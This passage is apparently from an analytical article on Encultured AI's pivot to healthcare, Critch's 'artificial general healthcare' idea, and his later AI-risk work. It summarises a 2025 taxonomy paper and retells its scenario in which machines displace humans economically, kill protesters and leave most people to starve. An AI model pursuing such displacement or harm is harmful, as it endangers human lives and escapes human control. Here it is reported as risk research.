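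The company extended this idea in its stated long-term aim of "artificial general healthcare" for anything from cells to groups of people. In the blog post quoted second-hand on awful.systems, it suggested that the theory needed to heal an autoimmune disorder might resemble the theory needed to heal a breakdown in a political system. It did not expect to control anything as large as a society, but wanted to be a contributing member of a healthy one. It also claimed continuity with its earlier goals, saying that its vision for 2027 and beyond "remains similar".

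The comparison between bodies and societies is suggestive, but it fails on the question of whose interests count. A healthy body constantly destroys its own cells, and nobody objects on the cells' behalf, but a country that treated its citizens this way would be monstrous, however well it sustained itself. Critch's list does include harmony with others, which could rule out such a country. But a factory that poisons a river may meet the other two conditions, sustaining itself and guarding its boundaries, very well. The moral judgment therefore depends mostly on harmony, which is the hardest of the three to define.

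A reader of Critch's essay objected that healthcare in this general sense is also highly relevant to machines. A data centre that repairs itself and keeps intruders out has at least two of the three features. The reader added that if technology could back up human minds or run them on computers, medicine for biological bodies would become mostly unnecessary. Critch does not appear to have replied.

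The part about machines exposes a tension between two of his reasons. His argument that healthcare strengthens the human economy requires that only humans and other living things buy health. But he also finds health technically interesting as a concept general enough to cover businesses and civilizations, and it is hard to exclude machines from a concept that broad. He could answer that a company can sell care to humans while studying the broader concept. That would be consistent, but progress on the broader concept might then help the machine economy as much as the human one. The part about uploaded minds is less troubling for a company that helps people prepare for medical appointments, since its patients have biological bodies and will need care for as long as they have them.

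### What the new service keeps

The aim of growing by serving users has survived best. Encultured AI judged in 2022 that it could grow safely in either games or healthcare. The founders liked that players were both the customers and the people the company helped, and the same is true of patients who hire the company directly.

Less of the plan for physical assistance has survived. In 2022 the founders marked healthcare "yes" for this because they were thinking of prosthetics and other wearables, which deal directly with a person's body. HealthcareAgents' work also concerns the body, but its AI handles only information, so it cannot drop a patient or grip an arm too tightly. In this respect the service is closer to therapy, which the founders marked "no". Even a game with simulated soft bodies would have tested more of what they had in mind.

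The plan for human data also changed a lot. The founders wanted many people on their platform partly to get data about human values. Critch says the company does not train AI on sensitive patient data, so it seems to have avoided the old privacy obstacle by doing without such data. This is an inference, since neither Critch nor the company has described the decision this way. If it is correct, the company gave up one of the original platform's purposes to enter healthcare.

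Encultured may not have given up experiments altogether. Critch's statement covers only training on sensitive data, so the company could still ask patients whether the questions it prepared were useful, or test its tools on the cases of patients who consent. He did not say whether it does either. Such tests would probably involve far fewer people than a popular game, but those people would have real problems and more reason to care about the answers.

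The shared testing platform at the centre of the 2022 plan has no visible successor. In the game announcement, Encultured AI still wanted to make its "scientific platform available to other institutions", but the waitlist form is only for patients and clinicians. Without a platform, the company can still learn about alignment from its own work, but other researchers cannot use its tests to compare their systems or check its findings.

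Moving to healthcare did not require this choice. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* reports on work by Yixing Jiang, Kameron Black and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. Black hopes that AI agents can reduce burnout by taking over some of clinicians' workload. Other researchers have built simulated medical record systems for testing agents and penalizing unsafe actions. A small company looking for clients might reasonably decide that it lacks the resources to build a similar system, but building one would have been the most direct way to carry the 2022 plan into medicine.

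### Research since the change

No paper, benchmark or research tool from the healthcare work appears to be public. The closest is theMultiplicity.ai, which compares models. Those comparisons are somewhat relevant to the founders' earlier interest in truthful AI, but theMultiplicity.ai is a commercial product with no known connection to healthcare.

Critch has continued to publish on AI risk, though apparently not through the company. He gave his affiliation as Berkeley in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he wrote with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. The paper sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or no one.

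Critch and Tsimerman's story for the unintentional category closely resembles industrial dehumanization. It describes step by step how people might die, whereas Critch's 2024 essay only listed possible causes, such as pollution and armed conflict. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters. Landowners earn more from solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than from crops. Food runs short, machines kill the people who protest violently, and most of the rest starve within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture. The story develops the fear behind Critch's business, but his remedy, healthcare, plays no part in it, and he and Tsimerman deliberately proposed no solutions.

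In September 2026, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, an independent nonprofit he had co-founded. He had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, two months earlier. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) names Critch as the institute's executive director and says it was founded on the premise that nobody has a rigorous understanding of what it would mean for AI to be safe, "even in theory". According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area and begin its first full research semester in January 2027. The institute plans to hold seminars and working groups, and will skip peer review where necessary to publish quickly.

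The premise is close to one of Critch's reasons for entering healthcare, where he hoped practical work would help settle what alignment means. The institute will approach a similar question through mathematics and share its results with other researchers, as the 2022 platform was supposed to do. Its subject differs from the one Critch chose in 2024, the future of human industries. Tsimerman told Be Giant that his focus is "squarely on the science of superintelligence", which is much closer to loss of control, the risk Critch had called less neglected. It is unclear whether Critch will keep running Encultured, which he had listed as his full-time job, alongside the institute.
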